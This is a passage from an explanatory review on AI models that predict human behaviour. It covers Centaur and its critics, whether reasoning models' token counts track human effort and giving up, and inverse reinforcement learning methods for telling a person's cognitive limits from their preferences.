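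They then created Centaur by further training Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on these texts. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained a small set of additional ones, amounting to 0.15% of the total. Only the participants' responses counted towards the training score, so the model learned to predict people's choices rather than the wording of experimenters' instructions. Binz and colleagues claim that Centaur can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language".

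A tenth of the participants were held back for testing. On these people's choices, Centaur had an average negative log-likelihood of 0.44, against 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for each task. A score of 0.44 is equivalent to giving every actual choice a probability of 64%, and 0.56 is equivalent to 57%. Centaur did better than the specialised model in all but one of the experiments that had such a model.

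The comparison somewhat favours Centaur. Binz and colleagues fitted each specialised model once for all participants, although psychologists usually fit such models to each person. Centaur reads everything a participant has done so far, so it can adjust to that person.

Further tests used experiments that differed from those in the training data. Psych-101 includes a task in which people choose between spaceships to look for treasure, and Centaur also predicted choices in a version with magic carpets. It predicted choices in a three-option version of a game that had only two options in the training data, scoring 0.42 against the specialised model's 0.98 (lower is better). It also did better than Llama on logical reasoning, a subject excluded from the training data, scoring 1.65 against 1.92.

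Centaur does not produce response times, but people tend to take longer to choose between more evenly matched options. Binz and colleagues therefore used Centaur's uncertainty about each choice to predict nearly 4 million response times. Their regression accounted for 87% of the variation, compared with 77% when they used the specialised models' uncertainty. Both percentages include differences between groups of responses that the regression adjusts for separately, so the 10-point gap is more informative than either percentage alone.

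### Predicting a choice and making one

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than simulating the person's behaviour from start to finish. Suppose someone chooses 100 times between two slot machines, one of which pays out more often for the first 50 choices and the other for the last 50. The person notices the change after a few losses and switches once. A rule that always predicts the same choice as last time gets 98 of the last 99 choices right, but a simulated player that follows this rule never switches machines.

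Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found a milder form of this problem in Centaur. When they had it play such a game with its own choices fed back to it instead of a person's, it switched machines less clearly than Llama did, although Centaur was the better predictor. In some runs it never switched. This is the weakest of their three tests because the comparison data came from a simple simulated learner, not from people.

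In the second test, people played short games with either one or six free choices. People explore more when they have six, because they can use what they learn. Centaur did not reproduce this difference, nor the way people's choices improve over the six. Binz and colleagues had concluded from the same task that Centaur behaves like people. Both findings can be correct, because they compared average winnings and a measure of exploration over the whole task, and these can match even if Centaur's pattern of choices differs from people's.

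The third test was a card-sorting task from outside the training data, in which people have to work out a hidden rule that changes without warning. Centaur made far more mistakes than people, both by sticking to the old rule and by abandoning the right one. A helper that only needs to predict the person's next action can correct its forecast after every real choice, but one that plans several steps ahead has to simulate the person, and small errors in the simulation can build up.

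### Does Centaur use the instructions?

Centaur may also predict choices for the wrong reasons. People's choices follow patterns, such as repeating or alternating, and a model could pick these up without using any information about the task. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks that Centaur predicts best. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when they removed the instructions or replaced them with an order always to answer J, and on two of the four when they removed everything except the participant's earlier choices. They conclude that Centaur doesn't understand instructions and relies on superficial patterns.

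The second condition is weaker evidence against Centaur than it looks. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do, and the participant in the record does not always answer J, so a good predictor should disregard the instruction to always answer J. Centaur also predicted significantly worse in every altered condition than with the full text, so it was using some of what Liu and Ding removed.

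Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, took up the question with many more tasks. They trained fourteen smaller language models on Psych-101 and removed parts of the text in 27 experiments. For a task with $k$ possible responses, they measured how much of the model's advantage over guessing survived:

$$R = \frac{\ln k - L_{\text{reduced text}}}{\ln k - L_{\text{full text}}}.$$

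With two responses, for example, a model whose score worsens from 0.44 to 0.50 keeps $(0.69 - 0.50)/(0.69 - 0.44)$, or about 76%, of its advantage.

| What the model sees | Advantage kept, on average |
|---|---|
| Full text | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| Sentences with the details replaced by phrases such as "some points" | −12% |
| Earlier choices only | −26% |

A negative figure means that the model predicted worse than an even guess. Earlier choices are therefore not enough in most experiments, and the models also need information about what participants saw and what happened after each choice. Instructions matter much less, which agrees with Liu and Ding. But Oh and Gobet did not retrain the models on the reduced texts, so some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar wording. Oh and Gobet also confirm that earlier choices are enough in two tasks that other critics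 had examined, so the shortcut exists but does not explain the general result.

The weak role of instructions is a practical problem for an AI helper that changes a person's task. A model can usually infer the person's goal from a few recorded choices, but the helper needs a good prediction before the person has made any choices under the new rules.

### Limits that the model does not have

Centaur's errors come from its data, and nothing in its design limits its memory or speed. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues tested it on tasks that went beyond this data. According to a news report quoted in *The human mind in software it is alive* (2025), Centaur recalled up to 256 digits in a memory test where people manage about seven, and the researchers could prompt it to respond in one millisecond. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues more generally that nobody has put the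 model through severe tests, and that a successful prediction does not explain anything.

In *Not Even Wrong* (2025), Orr, Cranford and colleagues make a similar point by comparing Centaur with cognitive architectures such as ACT-R. No serious theory of memory is compatible with people remembering long lists better than short ones. Centaur could learn to predict this if trained on such data, so its success is little evidence of how memory works. The paper also argues that "bounded rationality" means something only if the modeller specifies the bounds, and Centaur's modellers specify none. In *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026), the same group argues that Centaur does not perform 160 different tasks, because in each it only continues a story about somebody taking part in an experiment.

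Binz and colleagues' original paper gave some evidence against this kind of criticism. In one study, volunteers predicted human players' moves quite well but struggled with moves that a computer had generated to match the human statistics. Centaur showed the same difference, with 64% correct for human players and 35% for artificial ones. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur must therefore have picked up something important about human cognition. But any model trained only on human choices might do better with human players, whatever its internal workings. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) report that general language models given a description of one of Centaur's main tasks, but no training on it, predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. They warn against inferring a shared mechanism from similar behaviour.

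The dispute is partly about what Centaur is for. According to Orr and colleagues, an early version of the paper called it the first true unified model of human cognition, while the published version describes it as a step towards a theory. A designer who only wants predictions doesn't need an explanation, but the 256 digits are still a concern. A model with a built-in memory limit would predict forgetting in a situation that nobody had recorded, and Centaur may not.

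Oh and Gobet's results on new experiments suggest that this is a common problem. On held-out participants from familiar experiments, their models did about equally well whatever their size, and one with 0.6 billion parameters could match a copy of Centaur with 70 billion. On eighteen experiments from outside Psych-101, only three of the fourteen models beat the best language model that had no training on human choices. Larger models did better on these experiments, so Centaur, which is five times the size of the largest, may do better still. Adding more participants brought smaller and smaller gains, and Oh and Gobet suspect that a wider range of experiments would help more, but they did not test this.

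The text format is a further restriction. Many of the original participants looked at pictures or responded under time pressure, while Centaur is given a description written afterwards. Orr and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether people behave the same way when given the text versions. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that their format excludes experiments that cannot be put into words, which probably rules out much of the behaviour a robot or self-driving car needs to predict.

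### Tests at the four levels of fidelity

The table shows how far researchers have tested each model on choices, errors, time and changed conditions. A dash marks a level not tested in the studies described here. The percentages come from different sets of games, so they can't be used to rank the chess models.

| Model | Choices | Pattern of errors | Time and effort | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
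| Maia-3 | 57.1% of moves | – | – | Predicts less well than a clock-aware model when time is short |
| Allie | 55.9% of moves | – | Predicts thinking time without seeing the clock | – |
| Otter | 55.2% of moves | Too few blunders | – | – |
| Dziwniel and Lu's network | 56.2% of moves | Close to the human blunder rate | Average thinking time within about 0.2 seconds | Responds to an altered clock, with no human comparison |
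| Centaur | Beats specialised models in all but one experiment | Too many errors in card sorting | Its uncertainty helps predict response times | Handles new stories and a third option, but recalls far too many digits |

Researchers know least about how well these models predict behaviour when conditions change, which is what matters most for an assistant. The chess models were trained on games played with different amounts of time, but none of these tests involved a person whose situation an assistant had just changed.

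### Using a black box to improve an explicit model

Researchers can use a network that predicts people's choices well to find where their own theories fail. If both the network and a theory mispredict a choice, the choice may be random. If only the network predicts it, the theory has missed something. Oh and Gobet describe a case in which a network trained on 82.8 million four-in-a-row moves revealed systematic errors in a model of how people search.

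Binz and colleagues used Centaur in this way on an experiment with fewer than 100 participants, far too few to train a network from scratch. People chose between two products after seeing which of four experts approved of each one. Some experts were more reliable than others. The original study covered three strategies, including take-the-best. A language model given the records generated another, in which people choose the product with more approvals and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie.

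The new strategy predicted the choices better than the three original strategies, but much less well than Centaur. On a standard measure of fit where lower is better, it scored 182 and Centaur scored 73. The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted and the new strategy did not. In all of these, people had picked the product with fewer approvals because a more reliable expert had approved of it. The researchers therefore replaced the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two rules, and the score fell to 72. The final model predicts as well as Centaur on this task, and its weights show how much people rely on the number of approvals and how much on the reliability of the experts.

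## Whether language models spend effort as people do

Centaur learned from the choices of more than 60,000 people. A designer could skip this training if a language model that hasn't been trained on human choices could already simulate a person who puts in limited effort. The idea has become more plausible since late 2024, when companies began to release reasoning models. These models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and they write more for some problems than for others.

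A model could stand in for a person by making the same choices, finding the same problems hard, or giving up at the same points, and it can do one of these without the others. Suppose a model writes four times as much about the tangled maze as about the open one, then takes the far exit in both. The amount it writes reflects which maze is harder, but its choice in the tangled maze differs from the person's. A helper designed to offer directions just before someone gives up also has to predict when that will happen, and a ranking of mazes by difficulty isn't enough for that.

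### Choices

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, tested five models from 2024 on records of people choosing between gambles, such as 5 dollars for certain or an even chance of 10 dollars. Each of the 9,831 problems had answers from at least 15 people. A perfectly rational player would always take the gamble with the higher expected value, but people's choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning before predicting what a person would choose, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule and 0.61 with the real choices. Without written reasoning, it followed the rule much less closely but also predicted people less well. Its predictions came closer to human choices when the researchers asked it what monkeys would do.

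The same study tested inverse models, using 47 cases in which an onlooker infers someone's preferences from their choice between sets of objects. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human onlookers. People also seem to assume that others choose rationally, although they don't choose rationally themselves. The models' error is therefore hard to notice, because a designer will probably find their predictions sensible.

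Those models are now old, and tests of newer ones have had more mixed results. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) ran classic experiments on economic and financial decisions with several families of models. As the models became larger or more advanced, their answers to questions about preferences became more human-like, but the most advanced models often gave the rational answer to questions about beliefs. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* found that most models judge causes in a more rule-like way than people. For example, if a burglar or a passing lorry could have set off an alarm, learning that there was a lorry makes a burglar less likely. People tend to lower their estimate too little, but most of the models did not share this bias. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), however, argues that people and language models share mechanisms in everyday reasoning. Priyadarshini's *AI models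 like ChatGPT and Claude overestimate how smart humans really are* reports a study in which models again overestimated people, this time in strategic situations, where people have to anticipate one another.

A high rationality score can be evidence that a language model doesn't reason as people do. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, found that larger models generally score higher on a broad set of rationality tests. One of those tests is a version of the guessing game that gives a model more credit the closer its answer is to the equilibrium, although the equilibrium answer would usually lose against ordinary people.

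More reasoning does not always make a model less human, however. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* studied how much agents' choices change with how the options are presented, for instance when one is preselected. For the strongest models, more reasoning reduced the effect, but only to about the level seen in people. In the test with a preselected option, even the low effort setting for GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much as the minimal one. Reasoning made the models too rational about gambles, but about as steady as people when an option was preselected. A designer who wanted human-like choices would therefore need human data to find the right amount of reasoning for each task.

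### Which problems take longer

Researchers measure a model's effort by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its written reasoning, and compare this with the time people take. Tokens and seconds are different units, so the comparison can only show whether the two rise and fall together.

De Varda and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, compared how long people took to solve problems with how long a model's reasoning was, mainly using DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that anyone can download. They used seven tasks: arithmetic in figures and in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning, intuitive reasoning, and puzzles in which the solver infers how one coloured grid turns into another. The model reasoned at greater length on problems that took people longer. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not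 Dial*, report that the correlation across problems within a task averaged 0.57, while the correlation across task averages was 0.97. The 0.97 is based on only seven points, with arithmetic lowest and the coloured grids highest for both people and the model, so 0.57 is the better guide to how well the model would predict the time a person takes on a new problem.

Three published letters disputed what this means. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, argued that if longer reasoning reflects the work a problem needs, changing the length of the reasoning should change the model's accuracy. They varied the length for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and in one condition removed the reasoning. Accuracy hardly changed in five of six tasks. The model also wrote about as much for sums with one-digit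 numbers as for sums with two-digit numbers, which people found harder. The researchers suggested that developers train these models on examples in which harder problems have longer solutions, and that the models reproduce this pattern.

De Varda and colleagues replied that the length of the reasoning is linked to accuracy and follows the main sources of a problem's complexity. Hu and Wang's results support the second claim. They compared easier and harder sums in four ways: addition against subtraction, sums without and with carrying, two numbers against three, and one digit against two. With two models, three effort settings, and sums in both figures and words, this gave 48 comparisons, and in 47 of them the model wrote more for the harder kind. Carrying slowed people reliably when the sums were in figures but not when they were in words, and gpt-oss-120b showed the same difference. Vankov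 and colleagues' comparison of digits used only 12 sums, which may be why they missed the effect. These findings don't explain Vankov and colleagues' main result, however. If a model does as well without its written reasoning, the length of that reasoning may indicate that a problem is hard even though the reasoning isn't what solves it.

Hu and Wang also describe the other two letters. In one, Hu argued that the written steps may help the model produce its next words without recording the computation behind them. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) cites some evidence for this, a study in which 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. De Varda and colleagues replied that the number of steps can predict how long people take even if the steps aren't a faithful record. In MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, de Varda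 says that the steps often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right.

In the other letter, Dujmović compared people and models to a bird and a car to argue that two things can behave alike without working alike. De Varda and colleagues accept this. They claim only that people and models respond to the demands of a problem in similar ways, which they think is worth explaining. The two sides therefore disagree rather little about mechanism. A designer who only wants to forecast which questions will take people longest can use the correlation without knowing whether people and models share a mechanism, but a shared mechanism would give more reason to trust the forecast in new conditions.

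### Changing the effort setting

If a model's effort resembled a person's, reducing it might make the model behave somewhat like a person in a hurry. *Exstill* (2026) notes that OpenAI's reasoning models have an effort setting that runs from none to max, and that less effort gives faster answers with fewer tokens. A designer might hope to use this setting as an inference budget, in the sense used earlier.

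Hu and Wang tested gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss model at low, medium and high effort, and the match with human times barely changed. The correlation across the averages for six tasks was 0.89 at every setting, and the correlations within tasks were just as stable. Hu and Wang conclude that training fixes how a model divides its effort between problems, and that the setting only limits the total.

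The result is weaker than it sounds because the setting also did little to change the length of the reasoning. On arithmetic, both models wrote almost the same amount at low and high effort. Hu and Wang say that a stable match would be uninformative if the setting failed to alter the length. Their statistical tests, based on 12 pairs of correlations, were also inconclusive. The study does show that this setting is a poor way to make these two models imitate a person with less time.

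Training makes a much larger difference. In distillation, developers train one model to imitate another's written reasoning, usually to get a cheaper model. Hu and Wang cite a 2026 study in which the original models had an average correlation of 0.64 with human times, while the distilled models averaged only 0.34 even though they still wrote at length. This result counts against Vankov and colleagues' explanation, under which models trained only on worked examples should have reproduced the pattern best. The original models had also learned by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers, which may be why they matched people better. A designer who uses a distilled model therefore needs to test it against people separately, even if the original has been tested.

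### Explanations, invented words and hateful posts

Most of the seven tasks have answers that a computer can check, and developers train reasoning models on problems of this kind. Later studies used other kinds of problem. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) asked 120 people to choose the better explanation for a pair of facts. In one example, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The better explanation is that his phone rang during a performance. Longer items take longer to read, so Arthur corrected for length and still found correlations of 0.23 to 0.55 between the tokens a model used and the time people took, across seven reasoning models. People and models also tended to fail on the same items. People were right 82.5% of the time on items that DeepSeek-R1 got right, and 47.8%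 of the time on items it got wrong.

However, DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, also had a correlation of 0.20 when told to think step by step. The gap between it and DeepSeek-R1 was small enough to be due to chance, so some of the match may come from ordinary language training.

*Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for invented words. In its experiments, Italian speakers decided, for instance, whether "enfi" or "mavinchi" is closer in meaning to the Italian word for alcoholism. There is no right answer, but people agree more about some pairs than others, because parts of an invented word can suggest a meaning. The number of reasoning tokens that DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini used had no consistent relation to how hard people found each pair. In this experiment, no reasoning model agreed with individual people's choices reliably more often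 than a coin toss would, while a much simpler program that compares short strings of letters agreed 66% of the time. One possible reason is that language models split unfamiliar words into chunks that mean nothing to an Italian reader. If so, the models lack the information that makes a pair easy or hard for people, so the same pairs cannot be hard for them.

People and reasoning models can both spend more effort on harder choices even when there is no right answer, as Davidson (2026) showed in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*. 1,854 people and six reasoning models compared pairs of invented social media posts and chose which one more clearly broke a hate speech policy. If only one post contains a serious slur, a person can decide on that alone, much as in take-the-best. If both contain the same slur, the person has to consider other features, such as the topic or the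 replies. People took 31% longer in the second case, and the models wrote between 51% and 306% more.

Davidson's results also show how much the match depends on averaging, as the table of correlations makes clear.

| Study | One person's decision | One problem, averaged over people | A whole type of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Varda and colleagues, seven reasoning tasks | – | 0.57 on average | 0.97 |
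| Hu and Wang, six of those types of task | – | 0.24 to 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Arthur, choosing an explanation | – | 0.23 to 0.55 | – |
| Chen and colleagues, invented words | – | No consistent relation | – |
| Davidson, hate speech | 0.15 to 0.19 | – | 0.85 to 0.93 |

A model's reasoning could be very useful to a company that wants to know which kinds of post will take its moderators longest. It would be of little use to an agent helping one person with one decision, because a correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in time.

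### Failed attempts

All these comparisons concern how long people and models work on a problem on average. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, examined how long they work on attempts that fail. Using data released by de Varda and colleagues, Wang compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem, so that differences in difficulty between problems could not distort the result. The table shows how much longer or shorter successful attempts were than failed ones, measured in time for people and in tokens for six reasoning models.

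| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured grids | 27% longer | 21% shorter |
| Intuitive reasoning about everyday situations | 11% longer | 28% shorter |
| Relational reasoning | 52% longer | 36% longer |

On the coloured grids, people who fail have usually stopped sooner than people who succeed, while models that fail have usually written more. The intuitive task shows the same pattern, although the human difference there could be due to chance. Results on the relational task are unclear. When Wang analysed people and models separately, successful attempts were longer for both, but the models' result reversed in a joint analysis of the problems both groups were given. Each model made only five to eight errors on that task, so neither result deserves much weight.

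Models can agree with people about which problems take longest and still do the opposite when they fail. In an invented example of how this can happen, ten people and ten runs of a model attempt each of three puzzles, and the same number succeed in both groups.

| Puzzle (invented numbers) | Solved / failed | People, solved | People, failed | People, average | Model, solved | Model, failed | Model, average |
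|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 / 1 | 20 s | 10 s | 19 s | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 550 tokens |
| Medium | 6 / 4 | 40 s | 20 s | 32 s | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 1,400 tokens |
| Hard | 2 / 8 | 80 s | 40 s | 48 s | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 3,600 tokens |

The average time people spend on a puzzle and the average amount the model writes have a correlation of 0.98. Yet on every puzzle, people who fail give up in half the time a solution takes, while the model writes twice as much when it fails as when it succeeds. The correlation does not reflect this difference because it uses only averages that combine solved and failed attempts.

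Comparing all solved attempts with all failed ones can hide the human pattern too. In the invented data, people spend an average of 34 seconds when they succeed and 32 when they fail. The averages are close because most failures are on the hard puzzle, where both solved and failed attempts take longer. Wang found much the same on the real grids, where the overall difference for people was close to zero until the analysis compared attempts at the same puzzle.

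Some people who fail at the grids evidently stop early, while others work hard without success. The fastest quarter of people's failed attempts involved a median of 16 changes to the grid, and the slowest quarter a median of 79. The models' failed attempts differed from their successful ones even when they were equally long. The failed attempts contained more words such as "wait" and "hmm" on the grids, and more repetition on the relational task.

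These findings call for caution for several reasons. Each model attempted each problem only once, and the human records don't identify individuals, so the analysis compares different models and different people rather than stronger and weaker attempts by the same model or person. People who take longer may simply be more conscientious. The four models with the most data also failed on about 80% to 95% of the grids, which leaves few successes to compare. All six models are open, mostly from 2025, and the strongest current models may behave differently.

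Two studies of other systems loosely fit the pattern. *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models* found that OpenAI's o3 took a median of 2.5 seconds on surgery questions it got wrong and 2.0 seconds on those it got right. *How AI agents search* found that agents searching for information usually left shorter records when they answered correctly, though the effect was small and some agents did not show it. Neither study compared attempts at the same question, so both results may mean only that hard questions take longer.

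Wang explains the difference with the value of computation. A person who sees no promising next step has little reason to continue, however hard the problem is. A model may continue because its training leads it to rate further steps as worthwhile for longer, or because training rewarded length itself. If a helper in the tangled maze used such a model to predict when a person would give up, it would tend to expect a long search before a failure, and might offer directions after the person had settled for the near exit.

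To test whether the models' extra work is useful, Wang proposes giving the same model the same problem many times with randomly chosen token limits. If accuracy keeps rising with the limit, the long failures are a side effect of a policy that succeeds more often overall. If accuracy levels off while the reasoning keeps growing, the model is reasoning past the point where it helps.

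## Telling a cognitive limit from a preference

A helper that sees someone only in tangled mazes cannot tell whether they prefer the near exit or have a search budget of 3, which is too small to find the far route. Seeing them in the open maze would show which explanation is right, because the far route there takes only two steps to find.

Suppose someone who prefers the near exit takes the far one in the open maze with probability 0.05, as an occasional slip, while someone with a budget of 3 takes it with probability 0.95. If the helper starts with even odds and then sees the person take the far exit, Bayes' rule gives

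$$P(\text{budget of 3} \mid \text{far exit}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.05} = 0.95.$$

The answer is this clear only because the helper considered just two explanations. A person who dislikes winding corridors would also take the far exit in the open maze and the near one in the tangled maze. If the helper starts with equal odds on all three explanations, the budget and the dislike of winding corridors end up at 0.49 each. To tell them apart, the helper could mark the route on the floor of the tangled maze, which removes the need to search but leaves the corridor just as winding.

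Some ambiguity about the reward would remain even if people chose perfectly. Doubling the worth of both exits would not change a perfect chooser's behaviour. Adding a constant can change it, as *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) points out, because a bonus for every step walked would favour the longer route. More varied observations help reduce this ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that if actions have sufficiently different effects in the environments observed, a learned reward will carry over to new ones, even though the data still don't determine it completely. But inferring a reward from behaviour in this way requires an assumption about how the person turns rewards into actions, which is also unknown when the person has cognitive limits.

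### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of observation is enough to tell a person's cognitive limits from their preferences. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy and so contains all the person's skill, limits and biases. They assume the observer already knows the policy $\pi$, which is what the person would do in every situation, so the difficulty can't come from a shortage of data.

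The argument starts from the premise that behaviour shows only the policy $\pi$ that a planner $p$ produces from a reward $R$, written $p(R) = \pi$. Any planner and reward that together produce this policy fit the evidence equally well. Here are four pairs that fit the person in the two mazes.

| Planner | Reward | What the person is like |
|---|---|---|
| Searches three steps, then takes the best exit found | Far exit 10, near exit 6 | Wants the far exit but cannot always find it |
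| Follows one fixed rule, whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Wants nothing |
| Takes whichever action pays most at once | 1 for each action the person in fact takes, 0 for any other | Wants to do exactly what they do |
| Searches three steps, then takes the worst exit found | Far exit −10, near exit −6 | Prefers the near exit and tries to do badly |

A helper can observe more than a person's choices, for example by timing their hesitation or tracking their eyes. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a more generous case, in which the observer can read the program that a poker player called Alice runs. She has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. In one version, she calls because her cards suggest she will win and she wants the money. In another, she calls because Bob's confident manner suggests she will lose and she wants to flatter him by letting him win. The two programs are easy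 to tell apart, but only if the observer already trusts that the variable labelled as the chance of winning represents that chance. Hesitation is hard to interpret for the same reason. It can rule out particular search budgets, but a fixed rule that includes the pauses fits just as well.

The next premise is that a great many pairs of planner and reward fit the observed policy, because for any reward there is a planner that ignores it and returns that policy. This proof is correct, but it relies on planners that nobody would find plausible. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that if the helper cannot exclude these planners, then whatever it does, some reward that fits the evidence makes its shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible one.

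Researchers usually exclude absurd explanations by preferring simple ones, and the most original part of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is that this fails. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Given a program for any pair that fits, one can compute the policy by running the planner on the reward, and a few more lines of code turn that policy into the second or third row of the table. Those two rows are therefore never much more complex than the simplest pair that fits, and the fourth row needs only two minus signs.

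"Not much more complex" leaves some room for doubt, because complexity depends on the programming language, and the argument requires a reasonable one, which nobody has defined. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's weight, so ten extra bits would reduce it about a thousandfold. But the prior does little to rule out the fourth row, because a program that picks the lowest number is no longer than one that picks the highest. Penalising slow programs doesn't help either, since a rule that doesn't use the reward runs as fast as the policy itself.

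The remaining premise is that sensible pairs, the ones people would endorse, are more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it. A sensible pair has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, for instance that irrelevant numbers distort what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, both between cultures and with their own earlier judgements, so a sensible pair contains information about whoever is judging. This is the weakest premise, because a short theory with a few adjustable numbers might describe human planning quite well. But the conclusion hardly depends on it, because the absurd pairs are always close to the minimum complexity, so even a very compact theory could be only slightly simpler.

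People infer each other's preferences every day and often agree about them, so the argument does not show that the task is hopeless. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as evidence that people share assumptions they did not get from observation. The practical problem is choosing which assumptions to give a machine.

### Assuming a short list of biases

The most direct approach is to name the likely departures from perfect choice and infer them along with the preferences. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and temptation. They model temptation by dividing the value of anything $d$ days away by $1 + kd$. With $k = 1$, 100 dollars today beats 110 tomorrow, which is worth only 55 now. But 110 dollars in 31 days is worth 3.44 now and 100 dollars in 30 days only 3.23, so the person plans to wait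 for the 110 dollars, then changes their mind on day 30. A naive person doesn't foresee this change, while a sophisticated one does and so avoids walking past the temptation.

In one example, a person walks through a small town three times, eating twice at a doughnut shop and once at a vegetarian café. A model without temptation infers that the person prefers doughnuts. A model that includes temptation gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, because they took a detour around the doughnut shop to reach it and gave in only when they passed close to the shop. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% also thought the person preferred the café. This suggests that people don't simply count choices, though with so few judges the result could easily be an even split, and agreement between onlookers would not prove them right.

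The same study shows that one detour can have several explanations. If a closed noodle shop lies along the route, the walker may have been avoiding doughnuts or may have thought the shop was open. With no other information about the walker, both the onlookers and the model favoured explanations based on false beliefs or simple preferences over those based on temptation.

### Learning the bias from data

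A modeller can leave a bias off the list, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner itself in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They represented the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, which does not rule out the fourth row of the table, and then added one of two further assumptions. One is that the person is close to optimal, so training starts from a network that plans well. The other is that the modeller knows the person's goals in some tasks and can learn the planner from those tasks first.

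They tested this on 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator in small grids, including short-sighted, overconfident and easily tempted ones, with and without random errors. The table shows how much of the available reward a perfect planner would earn by acting on the inferred goals.

| How the program treats the demonstrator's planner | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes it is perfect | 67% |
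| Assumes the Boltzmann model | 80% |
| Learns it, with goals known in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 90% |
| Learns it, starting from a near-optimal planner | 86% |
| Learns it with neither assumption | 3% |

The last row is what Armstrong and Mindermann would expect. This version predicted behaviour best but learned almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted. For the demonstrator that planned perfectly, it predicted 72% of moves in grids with new walls, compared with 64% for the version that started near the optimum.

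Shah and colleagues were disappointed by their other results, which they attribute to the neural network planning only approximately. When they replaced it with an exact planner, the goals inferred from a perfect demonstrator earned 98% of the maximum, against about 87% with a learned planner. They conclude that approximate planning does more harm than the flexibility of learning does good. But their figures favour learning more than this conclusion suggests. With the exact planner, the inferred goals earned under 9% when an otherwise perfect demonstrator made random errors, and the average over all 12 was 72%. Exact planning works better when its assumptions are nearly right but can fail badly otherwise.

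With people too, an experimenter can know the goals in some tasks by telling them what to aim for. In *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys*, researchers told human participants which of two control objectives to use and checked that they could infer the objective from the participants' movements. They then applied the method to monkeys, who can't be told which objective to use. Similarly, a maze helper could offer a person 10 dollars at the far exit and 6 at the near one, estimate their search budget, and assume the same budget when it doesn't know what the exits are worth to them. This works only if the person searches as hard for the helper's money as for their own purposes.

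### Errors that reveal more than perfect choice

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a person's errors can make their goals easier to infer if the observer understands those errors. A perfect chooser takes the far exit whether it is worth 7 or 100, so an observer can't tell from the choice how much they want it. The person in the earlier example sees an even chance that the corridor leads out and loses 0.4 for each step of search. Searching the tangled maze takes eight steps, a loss of 3.2, so this person searches it only if the far exit is worth more than 12.4. A helper that knows the loss per step therefore learns something about how strongly the person prefers the far exit, whether or not they search.

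Chan and colleagues' main example is a simulated driver stuck behind a slower car, with one of four sets of preferences. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two other cars whatever its preferences are, so an observer learns almost nothing about them. A driver who plans only three steps ahead also merges if speed matters little to it, but swerves off the road to overtake if speed matters a lot. Watching this driver gives the observer about half the information needed to identify its preferences. In small random decision problems, seven of the eight kinds of error tested could, at some strength and given enough observations, reveal more about preferences than perfect choice did.

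The benefit depends on the observer having the right model. When Chan and colleagues treated a systematically biased person as a Boltzmann chooser, the inferred reward could be worse than the observer's initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person who heads for a small prize because they cannot see the larger one seems, under the Boltzmann model, to value the two almost equally. In many cases, an observer that assumed the right kind of error but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed the Boltzmann model. All of these people were simulated because, Chan and colleagues argue, nobody can look up a real person's true reward to check the answer.

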